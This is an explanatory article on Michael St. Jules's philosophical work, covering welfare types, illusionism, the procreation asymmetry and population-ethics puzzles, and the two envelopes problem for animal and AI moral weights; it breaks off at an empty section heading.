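# Michael St. Jules on suffering, population ethics and the welfare of animals and digital minds

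## St. Jules's work and the kinds of welfare it distinguishes

Michael St. Jules is a researcher in philosophy and animal welfare who publishes mostly on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. The interests listed on his Forum profile include the philosophy of mind, the ethics of creating new lives, decisions under deep uncertainty, and s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He was an associate researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities but had left by December 2024. There he contributed to a project, begun in May 2021 and described in Rethink Priorities' *The Moral Weight Project Sequence*, on whether benefits to humans count the same as benefits to chickens, carp or honey bees. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, which he wrote with Fischer and Shriver for that project, examines whether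 one brain might house many conscious subjects.

St. Jules also works on economics. In 2024 he posted several studies of fishing on the Forum. He argues in them, and again in *Fishing-aquaculture substitution and aquafeeds*, that when a stock is overfished, a change in demand can move the catch in the opposite direction. Biteau, Bry-Chevalier and colleagues, including St. Jules, concluded in *Insect-based livestock feeds are unlikely to become economically viable* (2024) that insect meal is too expensive to displace fishmeal and soy soon. He also comments often on other people's posts, and argues some of his positions there, notably on consciousness.

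Much of St. Jules's philosophical work bears on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special or foremost priority to reducing suffering. Anyone who holds such a view needs to know who can suffer and how to compare one sufferer with another. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A moral weight is a multiplier for comparing one being's welfare with another's, usually stated relative to a human. If a chicken had a weight of 0.1, its welfare would count for a tenth as much as the same amount of human welfare. St. Jules begins the 2024 sequence of posts *Welfare and moral weights* with the question of what kind of welfare is being compared.

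### Four types of welfare

St. Jules is concerned with subjective welfare, whose value depends only or mainly on the perspective or mental states of the individual who has it. In February 2024 he divided it into four types.

Hedonic states are feeling good and feeling bad, whether the cause is physical, like a burn, or psychological, like shame or a good joke. St. Jules is unsure whether hedonic states can be compared across individuals in general, though it may be possible between beings whose minds produce them in similar enough ways. He thinks the most promising approach is to measure something that a feeling immediately and necessarily involves in the mind, and he rejects counting active neurons.

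Felt desires are desires that one feels, such as hunger and craving, which draw a creature towards things, fear and disgust, which drive it away, and anger, which can do either. A creature can have a felt desire without acting on it. Felt desires may all involve motivational salience, a brain mechanism that pulls attention towards whatever is relevant to the desire. This suggests measuring a desire's strength by how hard it pulls at attention, or how hard it resists the effort to concentrate on something else. But this measure may only work within one individual. If a bee and a human each give a threat all their attention, their desires may be equally strong, or the human's may be stronger because the human has more attention to give. St. Jules leaves this open.

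Belief-like preferences are judgements or beliefs that something is good, bad, better or worse, whether or not any feeling goes with them. Examples include judging that a 10% chance of dying tomorrow is better than a lifetime of severe chronic pain, that one's life is going well, or that lying is wrong. St. Jules doubts that these preferences can be compared even among humans. He wants a method that gives no human vastly larger stakes than another and that also agrees with how each person, after reflection, ranks the things in their own life, but it is hard to meet both conditions. A utilitarian may judge a life by its total effect on everyone's welfare, while a strict deontologist may judge it by whether the person ever broke an absolute duty. Each can think their own life is far better than the other's, and that the stakes on their own view are far larger than those on the other.

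People outside philosophy disagree too. St. Jules cites a survey in Ghana and Kenya in which the research organisation IDinsight asked people to choose between saving a child's life and giving cash to a community. About 38% still preferred saving the life when the cash reached $10 million, the highest sum in the survey. Of those who switched to cash at a lower sum, 54% did so below $30,000. Putting everybody on the same ten-point scale would not establish that two people who answer "seven" have the same amount at stake.

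Choice-based preferences are what someone chooses or would choose. If you take the apple when you could have had the orange, you prefer the apple in this sense. St. Jules counts only voluntary choices made with conscious reasons, intentions or plans, which rules out reflexes. He thinks choice-based preferences are no easier to compare than belief-like preferences, partly because people's choices reflect their beliefs about value.

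### Whether the types come apart

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, doubted that these kinds of welfare are separate. The commenter wrote that felt desire looks a lot like the anticipation of pleasure, and that belief-like preferences look like a model of one's own and others' feelings and desires. Choices would just be the output, which is the only part that anyone else can observe.

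St. Jules agreed that the types influence each other constantly, but replied that experiments, introspection and human cases show they can occur separately. An addict can crave a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it and believing it would be better to stop. Somebody with motivational anhedonia can lack any drive towards things they would still enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues separate "wanting" from "liking" in the brain. This is decent evidence against treating desire as anticipated pleasure, since the addict's craving continues after the pleasure is lost. It is weaker evidence about belief-like preferences, which in humans could still be built out of feelings even when the two conflict. The separation may not be complete either. The philosopher Adam Shriver argues that in physical pain, for both humans and rats, unpleasantness and the desire to get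 away do not occur separately.

If the types of welfare can diverge, measuring one by another will sometimes give the wrong answer. Derek Parfit imagined being injected with a drug that causes, every morning, an extremely strong desire for another dose. The supply is ample, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. Judged by the sum of its satisfied desires, this would be a wonderful life. Most people would probably judge it worse than their own, and St. Jules is inclined to defer to their judgement, which is a global preference, a preference about one's life as a whole.

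Global preferences also pose a problem, because somebody could rewire you to be delighted with whatever life you have. St. Jules thinks the new satisfaction should not make up for frustrating your earlier preferences. The robust ways he knows to secure that result require denying that it does any good to create a preference and then satisfy it. This resembles the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create a life if it would be bad, but that its being good is no reason to create it.

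### Which types matter, and minds without feelings

St. Jules thinks hedonic states, felt desires and belief-like preferences all plausibly matter in themselves. He acknowledges that this means trading them off within a single life, and he expects there is no satisfactory, non-arbitrary way to do that. But it seems far worse to him to pick one type and disregard every being that lacks it. On his view, an animal that suffers would still matter even if it had no beliefs about value.

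All three kinds of welfare may share a common basis. The philosopher Luke Roelofs proposes that the conscious states that count are those that give their subject an apparent reason to act, by making some prospect seem attractive or some response seem called for. Pain, hunger and the conviction that a promise is binding all do this. If Roelofs is right, there is one broad kind of welfare, the subjective appearance of value. St. Jules finds this view attractive but notes that it makes welfare harder to compare. If pain matters only because of what it shares with belief-like preferences, which are hard to compare, then pain may be hard to compare too, at least between very different creatures.

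Choices don't fit this picture so well. Suppose a conscious being makes plans and carries them out, but nothing feels good or bad to it and it doesn't believe that anything matters. St. Jules can't find much, if anything, that would matter to such a being, so it is unclear what would be wrong with getting in its way. The philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a similar being that plays chess to win but takes no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing, and he concludes that winning does not benefit it. Locked-in syndrome also suggests that the ability to act isn't what makes things matter to someone. People with the syndrome can hardly move or act on the world, but this seems to make no difference to how much things can matter to them.

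David Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, conscious beings with no pleasure, pain or emotion, and Peter Carruthers has a similar character called Phenumb. St. Jules supposes that such beings still believe some things are better than others, and if so, they seem to him to matter. He points out that people care about many things because of principles they accept, without any particular feeling. He adds that some atypical humans, or future artificial intelligence, could be like this. So on his view an AI could be a moral patient without being able to suffer, and anyone who looked only for signs of pain or craving would miss it. This doesn't settle how much it would matter, and the Vulcan's welfare consists entirely of the type that St. Jules thinks is hardest to compare.

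The Vulcan and the chess player are also less different than they seem. Unlike the chess player, the Vulcan believes its goals matter. But St. Jules asks whether having a goal and acting to achieve it is already, in a minimal functional sense, a way of believing that the goal matters. If so, the chess player could matter minimally. This would set a very low bar for AI if goals were enough, but St. Jules also requires consciousness.

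### Consciousness, and the illusionist reading of it

St. Jules holds that a state counts as welfare only if its owner experiences it consciously or could do so in the right circumstances. This excludes many unconscious states. In one experiment he cites, psychologists flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to see, and the faces changed how much of a drink those people later consumed. Something like wanting had changed without their knowing. Being conscious *of* a bad state is not enough either. A person can be aware of a stranger's distress without feeling bad, and a system would not suffer merely by observing its own negative states.

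St. Jules holds an unusual view of consciousness called illusionism. Illusionists accept that people are conscious in some sense but deny that experience has phenomenal properties, the private "what it is like" quality that seems to resist physical explanation. An argument in the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's papers persuaded him. People consistently report that their experiences have this quality, and they could not do so unless their brains contained information depicting experience that way. That depiction, and the access that belief-forming systems have to it, are enough to explain the reports, so there is no need to suppose that the quality itself exists.

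Many people find illusionism incredible. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that it must be false because it implies that they are not conscious, and they are. St. Jules replied that illusionists deny only the phenomenal part, and that an obvious belief can be false, as when two equal lines look unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Another participant answered that the example shows only that obviousness is not an infinitely strong reason. St. Jules also responded to the argument that people infer everything else, including physics, from the data of experience, so no inference from those data can show that there are none. He would keep the data but stop describing them as phenomenal. He also says that his own intuitions about consciousness are relatively weak. This explains much of the disagreement, because the objection rests on how evident phenomenal experience seems, and it seems less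 evident to him than to his critics.

St. Jules accepts illusionism but still thinks pain matters, and he would ground moral status in whatever consciousness turns out to be. Kammerer is more radical, arguing in *Ethics without sentience* that if the mind is wholly material, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance. By contrast, *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?* recommends definitions of animal welfare that involve consciousness.

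Illusionism does change which creatures count as having experiences. On one reading, a creature has experiences only if it has the illusion in some form, which might be just a simple model of its own attention that it couldn't put into words. On another reading, the underlying reactions are enough, so bacteria and thermometers have experiences to some minimal degree. St. Jules leans towards requiring the illusion, but suspects there is no fact of the matter. Whether an AI with goals meets the consciousness requirement could therefore depend on a choice between readings that no experiment would settle.

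### Which animals have which types

St. Jules thinks many animals probably have conscious feelings and felt desires, and puts the probability at 80–95% for mammals. It is harder to tell whether animals also have belief-like preferences, which might seem to require language.

St. Jules puts 80% to nearly 100% on many animals, including many insects, having beliefs, and says the same of some existing AI systems. The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, misses the cat's swerve into a maple, and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. St. Jules argues that animals may also have beliefs about *value*. To believe that something is bad is, roughly, to represent it in a negative light and be moved to avoid it. Conscious unpleasantness already does both, so perhaps any animal that feels bad about something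 thereby judges it bad.

One might require more, such as awareness of one's own confidence or a general concept of badness. There is some evidence for the latter in pigs and rats. Experimenters trained pigs to press one lever repeatedly when a drug had made them anxious and to alternate between two levers otherwise, and the pigs applied the same rule when other things made them anxious. Rats treated the effects of an anxiety-inducing drug as similar to drug withdrawal, exposure to a predator and defeat by a rival male, and anti-anxiety drugs blocked the response. These animals seem able to recognize anxiety as a distinct kind of state, although the biologists Georgia Mason and J. Michelle Lavery caution that they might do so without awareness, much as people with blindsight guess correctly about objects they do not consciously see. St. Jules found no studies of whether animals group anxiety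 with other bad states such as hunger or disgust.

St. Jules gives a 30–80% probability that conscious feelings and desires are enough for belief-like preferences. Multiplying this by his 80–95% probability that mammals have such feelings and desires gives 24–76% for mammals having belief-like preferences. He raises that to 40–90% because mammals, including rats, seem to do more than feel. He gives birds 30–80%. He calls the numbers fairly arbitrary. The ranges are wide mostly because it is unclear what a judgement is, which more experiments on rats would not resolve.

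St. Jules himself says that attributing global preferences to animals is a stretch. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that a dog cannot assess its life, because doing so requires self-awareness and a decision about which standards to use. St. Jules replies with the example of a person with severe amnesia who judges their life so far by how they feel right now. That still seems to be a judgement about a life, so an animal's present feelings might be a very short-sighted judgement of the same kind. However, the amnesiac has the idea of a life to judge, and it isn't clear that a dog does.

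As for choices, many animals act voluntarily, but it is much less clear which are conscious of their plans. Surprisingly, honey bees may be. A bee watching another's waggle dance receives directions to food, so if bees are conscious at all, it is in effect conscious of a rough plan. This does not settle how much any animal's welfare weighs. St. Jules addresses that in a separate argument, about the "two envelopes" problem, for using human welfare as the unit.

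### Suffering and pleasure

In *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, from August 2024, St. Jules uses these distinctions to analyze suffering. If suffering had almost no effect on your attention, so that you could easily ignore it, its cause, and anything that might relieve it, he would call it mild at most, and perhaps not suffering at all. So suffering seems to include both unpleasantness and desire, in the sense of motivational salience. Pleasure does not seem to require desire. In studies of drug users, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted a drug such as cocaine without reducing how much they said they enjoyed it. On this view, the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, and suffering is unpleasantness combined with desire.

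Philosophers disagree about what pleasure's opposite is. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, treats being the opposite of pleasure as a basic feature of pain that theories of the two have to explain. Massin (2014), in *Pleasure and Its Contraries*, argues that pleasure has two contraries, unpleasure and indifference, which is close to St. Jules's position. The Center for Reducing Suffering has published a stronger claim, that no positive feeling is the opposite of suffering or even of discomfort. St. Jules's argument does not support this, because he treats pleasure and unpleasantness as true opposites. He discussed the question again in May 2025 with Whipple (2025), in *Podcast episode with Michael St. Jules*, and one listener was struck by his scepticism about reflexively utilitarian ways of measuring wellbeing.

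A commenter on the August post proposed a rival account, in which suffering is displeasure plus *involuntary attention* to it, and wanting results from the two. St. Jules was sympathetic but hesitated because an unpleasant thought sometimes forces attention away from itself. The commenter pointed out that a beeping watch grabs attention without anyone wanting anything. St. Jules answered that the brain handles sudden stimuli through a different mechanism than desire, so the watch is not a counterexample to his view.

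Another commenter described feeling sad, without any unpleasant sensation, while watching a bug struggle on its back. St. Jules replied that emotions can be unpleasant too, and that empathy for another's pain involves the brain regions responsible for pain's unpleasantness but not those responsible for its sensory qualities. He wasn't sure whether ordinary sadness counts as suffering.

If the two-part account is right, suffering has two intensities, since a state can be very unpleasant while the desire for it to stop is weak, or the reverse. A single scale from agony through zero to bliss is then incomplete, because pleasure can be the opposite of unpleasantness but isn't obviously the opposite of that desire. St. Jules grants that some function could combine the two intensities into one measure of badness. His account doesn't specify the function, and the choice would affect how much pleasure,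 if any, could make up for an episode of suffering.

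## Whether there is reason to create happy lives

According to the procreation asymmetry, a couple shouldn't have a child they know would be miserable, but may choose whether to have a happy one. Many people find this intuitive, and St. Jules has defended it since 2019.

The asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, is harder to defend than it looks. If a life can be so bad that we have reason not to create it, why can't a life be so good that we have reason to create it? The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that any argument against creating miserable lives works just as well in favour of creating flourishing ones. Intuition may not settle the matter either. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) mentions an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants had intuitions contrary to the asymmetry, though Jonas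 Aaron argues that the experiment did not test those intuitions properly. St. Jules wanted an argument that didn't rest on intuition alone.

### Interests that depend on existing

St. Jules built on the work of the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existing. Similarly, making a promise gives you a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them.

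St. Jules turns this into a diagram. Someone could have a bad life, a neutral life or a good life, or could never exist. Draw an arrow from one of these states to another whenever the person in the first would have a stronger interest in being in the second. Arrows lead from the bad life up to the neutral and good ones, and also across to nonexistence. An arrow leads from the neutral life up to the good one. No arrow leaves nonexistence, because someone who never exists has no interests. (Killing is different, since people who already exist usually want to go on living.)

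The rule is then not to choose an outcome if the people in it would, on the whole, have a stronger interest in another outcome, unless the people in that other outcome would have at least as strong an interest in the first. Creating a miserable child breaks this rule, but creating a happy child or no child does not.

St. Jules is agnostic about whether happy people have an interest in existing, and his view does not require him to deny that they do. If they do, parents who have a happy child have a reason not to regret having the child. That reason depends on the child existing, so it doesn't apply to parents who never have the child.

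Stijn Bruers, who has his own theory of population ethics, objected that the rule assumes what it is meant to prove. It counts the interests of people at the tail of each arrow, but an equally reasonable rule would count the interests of those at the head. Under that rule, one outcome is better than a second if the people in the first would have a stronger interest in it than in the second, and the people in the second would not have an even stronger interest in the second over the first. Bruers's rule reverses the asymmetry, giving an arrow from nonexistence to the good life and none from the bad life to nonexistence.

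St. Jules replied that only his own rule makes choices stable. Parents who ignored a future child's misery when deciding whether to have the child would take that misery into account after the birth and end the child's life for its own sake. They would then repeat the cycle, changing their minds each time. This is a money pump, a series of choices that each look fine but together leave you worse off for nothing. Parents who decline to have a happy child face no such pressure to change their minds. Bruers wasn't fully convinced but thought the argument could be valid, since it resembled a point about inconsistency over time in his own work.

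The reply defeats Bruers's rule, but few people hold that rule by itself. The usual rival is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Total utilitarians count both misery and happiness before the child is born, so they never make the parents' first mistake. They think leaving out a happy person counts against an outcome even when nobody in that outcome minds. St. Jules thinks it doesn't, and the stability argument assumes this. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) make a similar complaint about Frick's account, which they say works only by appealing to a further asymmetry that it doesn't explain.

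### Measuring harm by the options

St. Jules recommended a theory by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that expresses these ideas as a calculation. The harm to each person who exists in an outcome is the highest welfare they could have had under any available option, minus their welfare in that outcome. Nonexistence counts as zero welfare, and people who don't exist in an outcome suffer no harm in it. The right choice is the option with the smallest total harm.

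Suppose the options are having no child and having a child with welfare 5. Having no child harms nobody. A child at 5 is as well off as it could be, so having it harms nobody either, and both choices are fine. A child at −5 would suffer a harm of 5, because it could have had zero by not existing. The measure therefore implies both halves of the asymmetry.

If there is a third option, the same child at 10, then having the child at 5 does a harm of 5, while the other two options do none. "No child" is now better than "child at 5", though the two were tied before and nothing about either has changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. Many people find the principle obvious, but there is some case for violating it here, since it seems worse to give a child a hard life when you could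 easily have given it a good one.

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry and keeps the principle that irrelevant alternatives make no difference is led to a form of antinatalism. The child at 10 is better than the child at 5, and by the asymmetry, the child at 10 is no better than no child. So no child is better than the child at 5, and by the principle, this holds even when 10 was never possible. Almost any life could have been better, so the same reasoning applies to almost everyone. Other things being equal, it would be better not to create anyone whose life falls short of the best possible. Other things are rarely equal, because children affect other people, but St. Jules would still rather give up the principle than accept this conclusion.

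*Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* argues that the intuition behind the slogan "making people happy, not making happy people" can lead you into a money pump. If you are indifferent between Alice never existing and Alice existing at a welfare level of either 5 or 10, you might accept a cent to swap Alice at 10 for no Alice, and another cent to swap no Alice for Alice at 5. You would then pay a dollar to raise her back to 10. The post targets ordinary intuitions and grants that many views in the literature avoid this problem. For example, someone who holds Meacham's view avoids it if they consider all three options from the start, because they then never choose Alice at 5.

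In practice, different options often lead to different children being born. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, describes a carbon policy that is slightly worse for the 8 billion people alive now but gives trillions of people much better lives from two centuries on. The policy would change when people conceive, so those trillions would be different people from those who would live under business as usual. On a narrow person-affecting view, business as usual makes none of the future people worse off than they could have been, because they would not exist under the policy. On a wide view, it is better for a person to exist at welfare level 10 than for a different person to exist at level 5, even though we have no reason to create either. Meacham gets this result by pairing people in one outcome with counterparts in the other and measuring harm between them.

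Pairing also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a small one with wonderful lives. Ten people with welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, while 10,000 people with welfare of 1 each have a total of 10,000, so total utilitarianism favours the larger group. On Meacham's measure, the small group involves no harm. In the large group, ten people have counterparts at 100, so they lose 99 each, for a total harm of 990.

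The measure also has a problem. Suppose you can create two people with welfare levels of 10 and 9, the same two with levels of 9 and 10, or nobody. By this measure, creating them either way does a harm of 1, so you must create nobody, even though both lives would be excellent.

### Caring about what people care about

In January 2025 St. Jules posted three parts of a sequence called *Radical empathy*, which rebuilds the argument around the things people care about. He favours what he calls object views. On these views, if Alice wants Bobby to flourish, his flourishing matters on her behalf, but her own satisfaction matters only if she cares about it too.

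In his main example, Bobby's parents die, and Alice adopts him and comes to love him. Bobby would have been better off if his parents had lived, and Alice, whose love is unselfish, wishes they had, even though she would then never have met him. A theory that treats her love as good in itself implies that, as far as that love is concerned, it is better that the parents died. Antifrustrationism, on which frustrated desires are bad and satisfied ones are no better than none, avoids this. But it also implies that, as far as Alice's love is concerned, it would have been no worse if Bobby had died with his parents. St. Jules asks what Alice would want if she loved Bobby. She would want his parents to survive, and if they do, she has no love for Bobby that gives her a reason to object.

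The asymmetry follows in the same way. When someone hates the pain they are in, that attitude counts against the pain, but if nobody exists, there is no attitude to count in favour of pleasure.

*Some implications of radical empathy* narrows the first half of the asymmetry by arguing that suffering counts against a life only if the sufferer minds the experience itself. Some suffering is about something else. Fear of a bear is about the bear, and grief is about the person who died, so killing the mourner wouldn't give them what they want. St. Jules thinks that humans and many other animals do mind unpleasantness when it is intense enough, but that some possible beings might not.

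He applies the asymmetry to preferences as well as people. Maximizing almost any measure of welfare can favour replacing what someone cares about, against their wishes, with things that are easier to provide, as in the earlier case of rewiring a person. St. Jules thinks it reasonably likely that people will be able to do this to artificial minds. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li describes a parallel in ordinary prudence, where you have no reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

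### Wilma's choice

The view behind these posts resembles weak actualism, which permits an option only if no alternative would be better overall for the people who would exist if you chose that option. Sometimes this rules out every option. In an example from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single, so both choices are forbidden. St. Jules would compare the strength of the two preferences and choose the outcome you would regret less.

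Choices between three or more options are harder. Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine Wilma, who wants a child despite having a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. An expensive and painful cure would let her have a happy child, Pebbles.

| Option | Wilma's welfare | Pebbles's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
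| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off under another option, at 12, so weak actualism forbids staying childless. If she has Pebbles without the cure, their total is 11, but it would have been 12 with the cure, so weak actualism forbids that too. She must therefore take the cure and have Pebbles, which leaves her 8 points worse off than if she stayed childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. It is an awkward result for a theory meant to explain why nobody has to create happy people.

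The same reasoning can lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion. In an example with three options, the first has ten people at welfare level 100. The second puts them at 101 and adds 10,000 people at 1. The third puts all 10,010 people at 2. The original ten would prefer the second option to the first, and the people in the second would gain in total from the third, so only the third option remains. St. Jules had raised this kind of problem for actualist and similar views in an April 2024 post titled *Repugnance and replacement*. The replacement problem is that these views can permit killing Bob to make room for Sally if Sally would gain more than Bob would lose.

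In comments from 2026, St. Jules says that weak actualism is myopic and proposes backward induction, which means working out where a choice would lead before making it. Wilma's only complaint about being childless is that she could have had Pebbles without the cure. But she knows that, once Pebbles's interests count, she would have to take the cure. Her choice is therefore between staying childless at 10 and taking the cure at 2, and she may stay childless. Similarly, the original ten can foresee that moving to 101 would leave everyone at 2, and they can stay where they are.

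Campbell and Kaczmarek consider and reject a similar theory, which they call No Regrets Actualism. Suppose Wilma can either stay childless or make her own life slightly better by creating someone whose life is hellish. If she stays childless, she would prefer to have created the person. If she creates the person, the two of them together would have done better had she stayed childless. Each option defeats the other, so the theory permits both, including creating the hellish life.

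St. Jules's original rule handles this case, because the victim's interest in not existing is far stronger than Wilma's interest in a slight benefit. If he combines that comparison with backward induction, he can handle both of Campbell and Kaczmarek's examples. It is less clear whether the combination works in general, since he has so far offered it only in an unpublished draft. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) uses backward induction to argue against actualism, the claim that only actual people matter.

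Meacham's measure avoids the trap without any of this. By that measure, staying childless causes a harm of 2, having Pebbles without the cure causes 11, and taking the cure causes 10. So the theory St. Jules recommended in 2019 handles Wilma's case better than weak actualism does.

### Whether one world is better than another

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave St. Jules a harder case involving four possible worlds. A dash means that the person never exists in that world.

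| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same people, and welfare adds up to 9 in both, although Mogensen says that D has more. The argument only needs D to be as good as C, since D is then as good as B. If B is better than A, then D is better than A too. But D is just A with an extra happy person, and adding a happy person was supposed to be neutral. So B is not better than A, even though A contains a miserable person and B has two people with good lives instead. Mogensen finds this absurd.

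St. Jules admitted the example seemed "pretty compelling" against the idea of a single ranking of outcomes as good or bad. But he said such a ranking isn't very important to him. He cares about what is better or worse for someone, or from some perspective, and about how to trade those perspectives off. This is consistent, but it gives up an important claim. Most people who want to prevent miserable lives would also like to say that the world is better without those lives.

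*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* raises a different difficulty, based on cases in which one person splits into two. Thornley argues that person-affecting views must either face versions of their rivals' problems or not be very person-affecting.

St. Jules told the symposium that he was "~100%" sure that creating moral patients has no benefit in itself. When another participant asked how anyone could be so sure about population ethics, he said he is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. The figure is his prediction of what he would still believe after reflection, and it isn't much evidence for anyone who starts with different intuitions.

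### The long-term future

According to the astronomical waste argument, the future could hold so many happy lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else. If St. Jules is right, this argument fails, because people who never exist don't lose anything. Extinction would still be terrible for the billions of people it killed, and it could also be good or bad for others, such as other animals or aliens. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, the Forum user EJT (2024) writes that effective altruists probably spend far too much on existential risk if such views are true, and far too little if they are false.

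St. Jules cares about future people if they are going to exist. At the symposium he argued that our descendants, human or artificial, could vastly outnumber the people alive now, so it seems better to work on how well their lives go than on whether they exist. MacAskill objected that nearly everything we do changes who will exist, so we can't benefit these people either. St. Jules agreed that on a narrow view we mostly can't, but on a wide view we can still cause better-off people to exist instead of worse-off ones, and on either view we can prevent bad lives.

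St. Jules's argument does not imply that extinction would be good. On a very strict version of the asymmetry, the risk of a single bad life might be enough to make extinction good. But the argument also fits a milder version, on which creating a group of people is wrong if their expected total welfare is negative and optional if it is positive. Good lives can then make up for bad ones, though they still give no reason to create the group.

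The view does come close to negative utilitarianism, on which only reducing suffering matters, if you add a wide person-affecting view, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and empty individualism. Empty individualism is the idea that each moment of experience belongs to a separate individual. On these three assumptions, every moment that falls short of the best possible is worse than nothing, and no happy moment can make up for it. With a narrow view and empty individualism, we can't make anyone's life better, and the only good we can do for anyone is to prevent bad moments from existing. St. Jules gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He also says he could accept the usual utilitarian trade-offs between pleasure and suffering within the life of someone who will exist anyway.

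He has written little about extinction from AI or about s-risks specifically. On LessWrong, he has written two short posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the name MichaelStJules. In 2021 he asked whether to hardcode an AGI to need human approval indefinitely, and in 2022 he asked what to do if AGI were a year away. In October 2024 he suggested in his running thread, *MichaelStJules's Quick takes* (2019), that the Forum hold a debate on extinction risks versus s-risks.

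Others have moved towards similar priorities for different reasons. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift towards AI risks other than extinction. She suggests better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress and worries about American government as possible causes, and doesn't mention population ethics. The distinction between kinds of risk also affects how AI safety work is classified. MacAskill pointed out at Tremlett's symposium that if AI wiped out humanity and built its own civilization, intelligent life from Earth would not have gone extinct. If extinction means the end of all such life, most alignment work is about improving the future, which St. Jules's view supports.

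St. Jules also asked whether an individual has a better chance of influencing values than of preventing extinction. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and one person is very unlikely to make the difference. But the values that future agents lock in could vary by degrees, and a small change to them seems easier to achieve. If those values lasted, even a small change could affect an astronomical number of lives.

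## How to weigh animals and artificial minds against humans

A donor who wants to reduce suffering may have to choose between helping people and helping chickens. The choice depends on a chicken's moral weight, which nobody knows. The donor could give each possible weight a probability and take the average, or expected value, but the answer depends on whether the unit is a human's moral weight or a chicken's.

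### The two envelopes problem

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the difficulty in 2018. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. In human units, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5%, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens isn't. If we instead measure in chickens, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and helping the humans is far better in both cases. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

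The problem arises even when neither possible weight is zero. Suppose a chicken counts 1/100 or 1/10,000 as much as a human, with a 50% chance of each.

| Unit | If a chicken counts 1/100 | If a chicken counts 1/10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | chicken = 0.01 | chicken = 0.0001 | chicken = 0.00505 |
| Chicken = 1 | human = 100 | human = 10,000 | human = 5,050 |

In human units, a chicken's expected weight is 0.505% of a human's, so 1,000 chickens outweigh five humans. In chicken units, a human's expected weight is 5,050 chickens, which makes a chicken worth about 0.02% of a human, so 1,000 chickens don't outweigh one human. The two values for a chicken differ by a factor of about 25, although the probabilities are the same.

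They differ because the expectation of a ratio is not the inverse of the expectation of the inverse ratio. The larger number dominates each average. In the first row, that number is 0.01, from the scenario where chickens matter more relative to humans. In the second row, it is 10,000, from the scenario where they matter less. Setting a chicken's worth at 1 in both scenarios also implicitly assumes that a human is worth 100 times as much in the second scenario as in the first, so the stakes are higher in the second scenario and it counts for far more in the average.

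The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one. The other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times what you have, so you should switch. But the same argument would apply if you had picked the other envelope.

### Fixing the human unit

St. Jules argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) that we should hold the value of human welfare fixed when comparing it with the welfare of other beings. We know the value of welfare from our own experience, and we value that experience directly, whatever produces it. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion wouldn't make your headache matter less. St. Jules cites Luke Muehlhauser, who studied animal consciousness for Open Philanthropy and describes spraining an ankle and thinking, "whatever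 this is, I sure hope nothing like it happens to fish!"

On this view, our uncertainty about chickens is mostly about facts. We don't know whether a chicken's brain does whatever ours does when we suffer, or how strongly. St. Jules compares learning the answer to finding out that ice is water. If you valued water, you would learn that the world contained more of it, but a litre of it would matter as much as before.

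People understand a chicken's suffering only by comparison with their own, so it is a poor unit for measuring welfare. Chickens may also turn out to be unable to suffer, in which case the unit would be zero and the calculation would require dividing by zero. St. Jules concedes in a footnote that this second problem could in principle affect the human unit too, since any given kind of human welfare might turn out not to matter. His case for the human unit therefore rests mainly on people's direct experience of human welfare.

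Until around December 2023, St. Jules was very sceptical of such comparisons, partly because of the two envelopes problem, and he had planned to use some of the post's material in a piece arguing against them. He credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of treating the problem as uncertainty about facts, measured against what we experience directly.

### Uncertainty about the human unit

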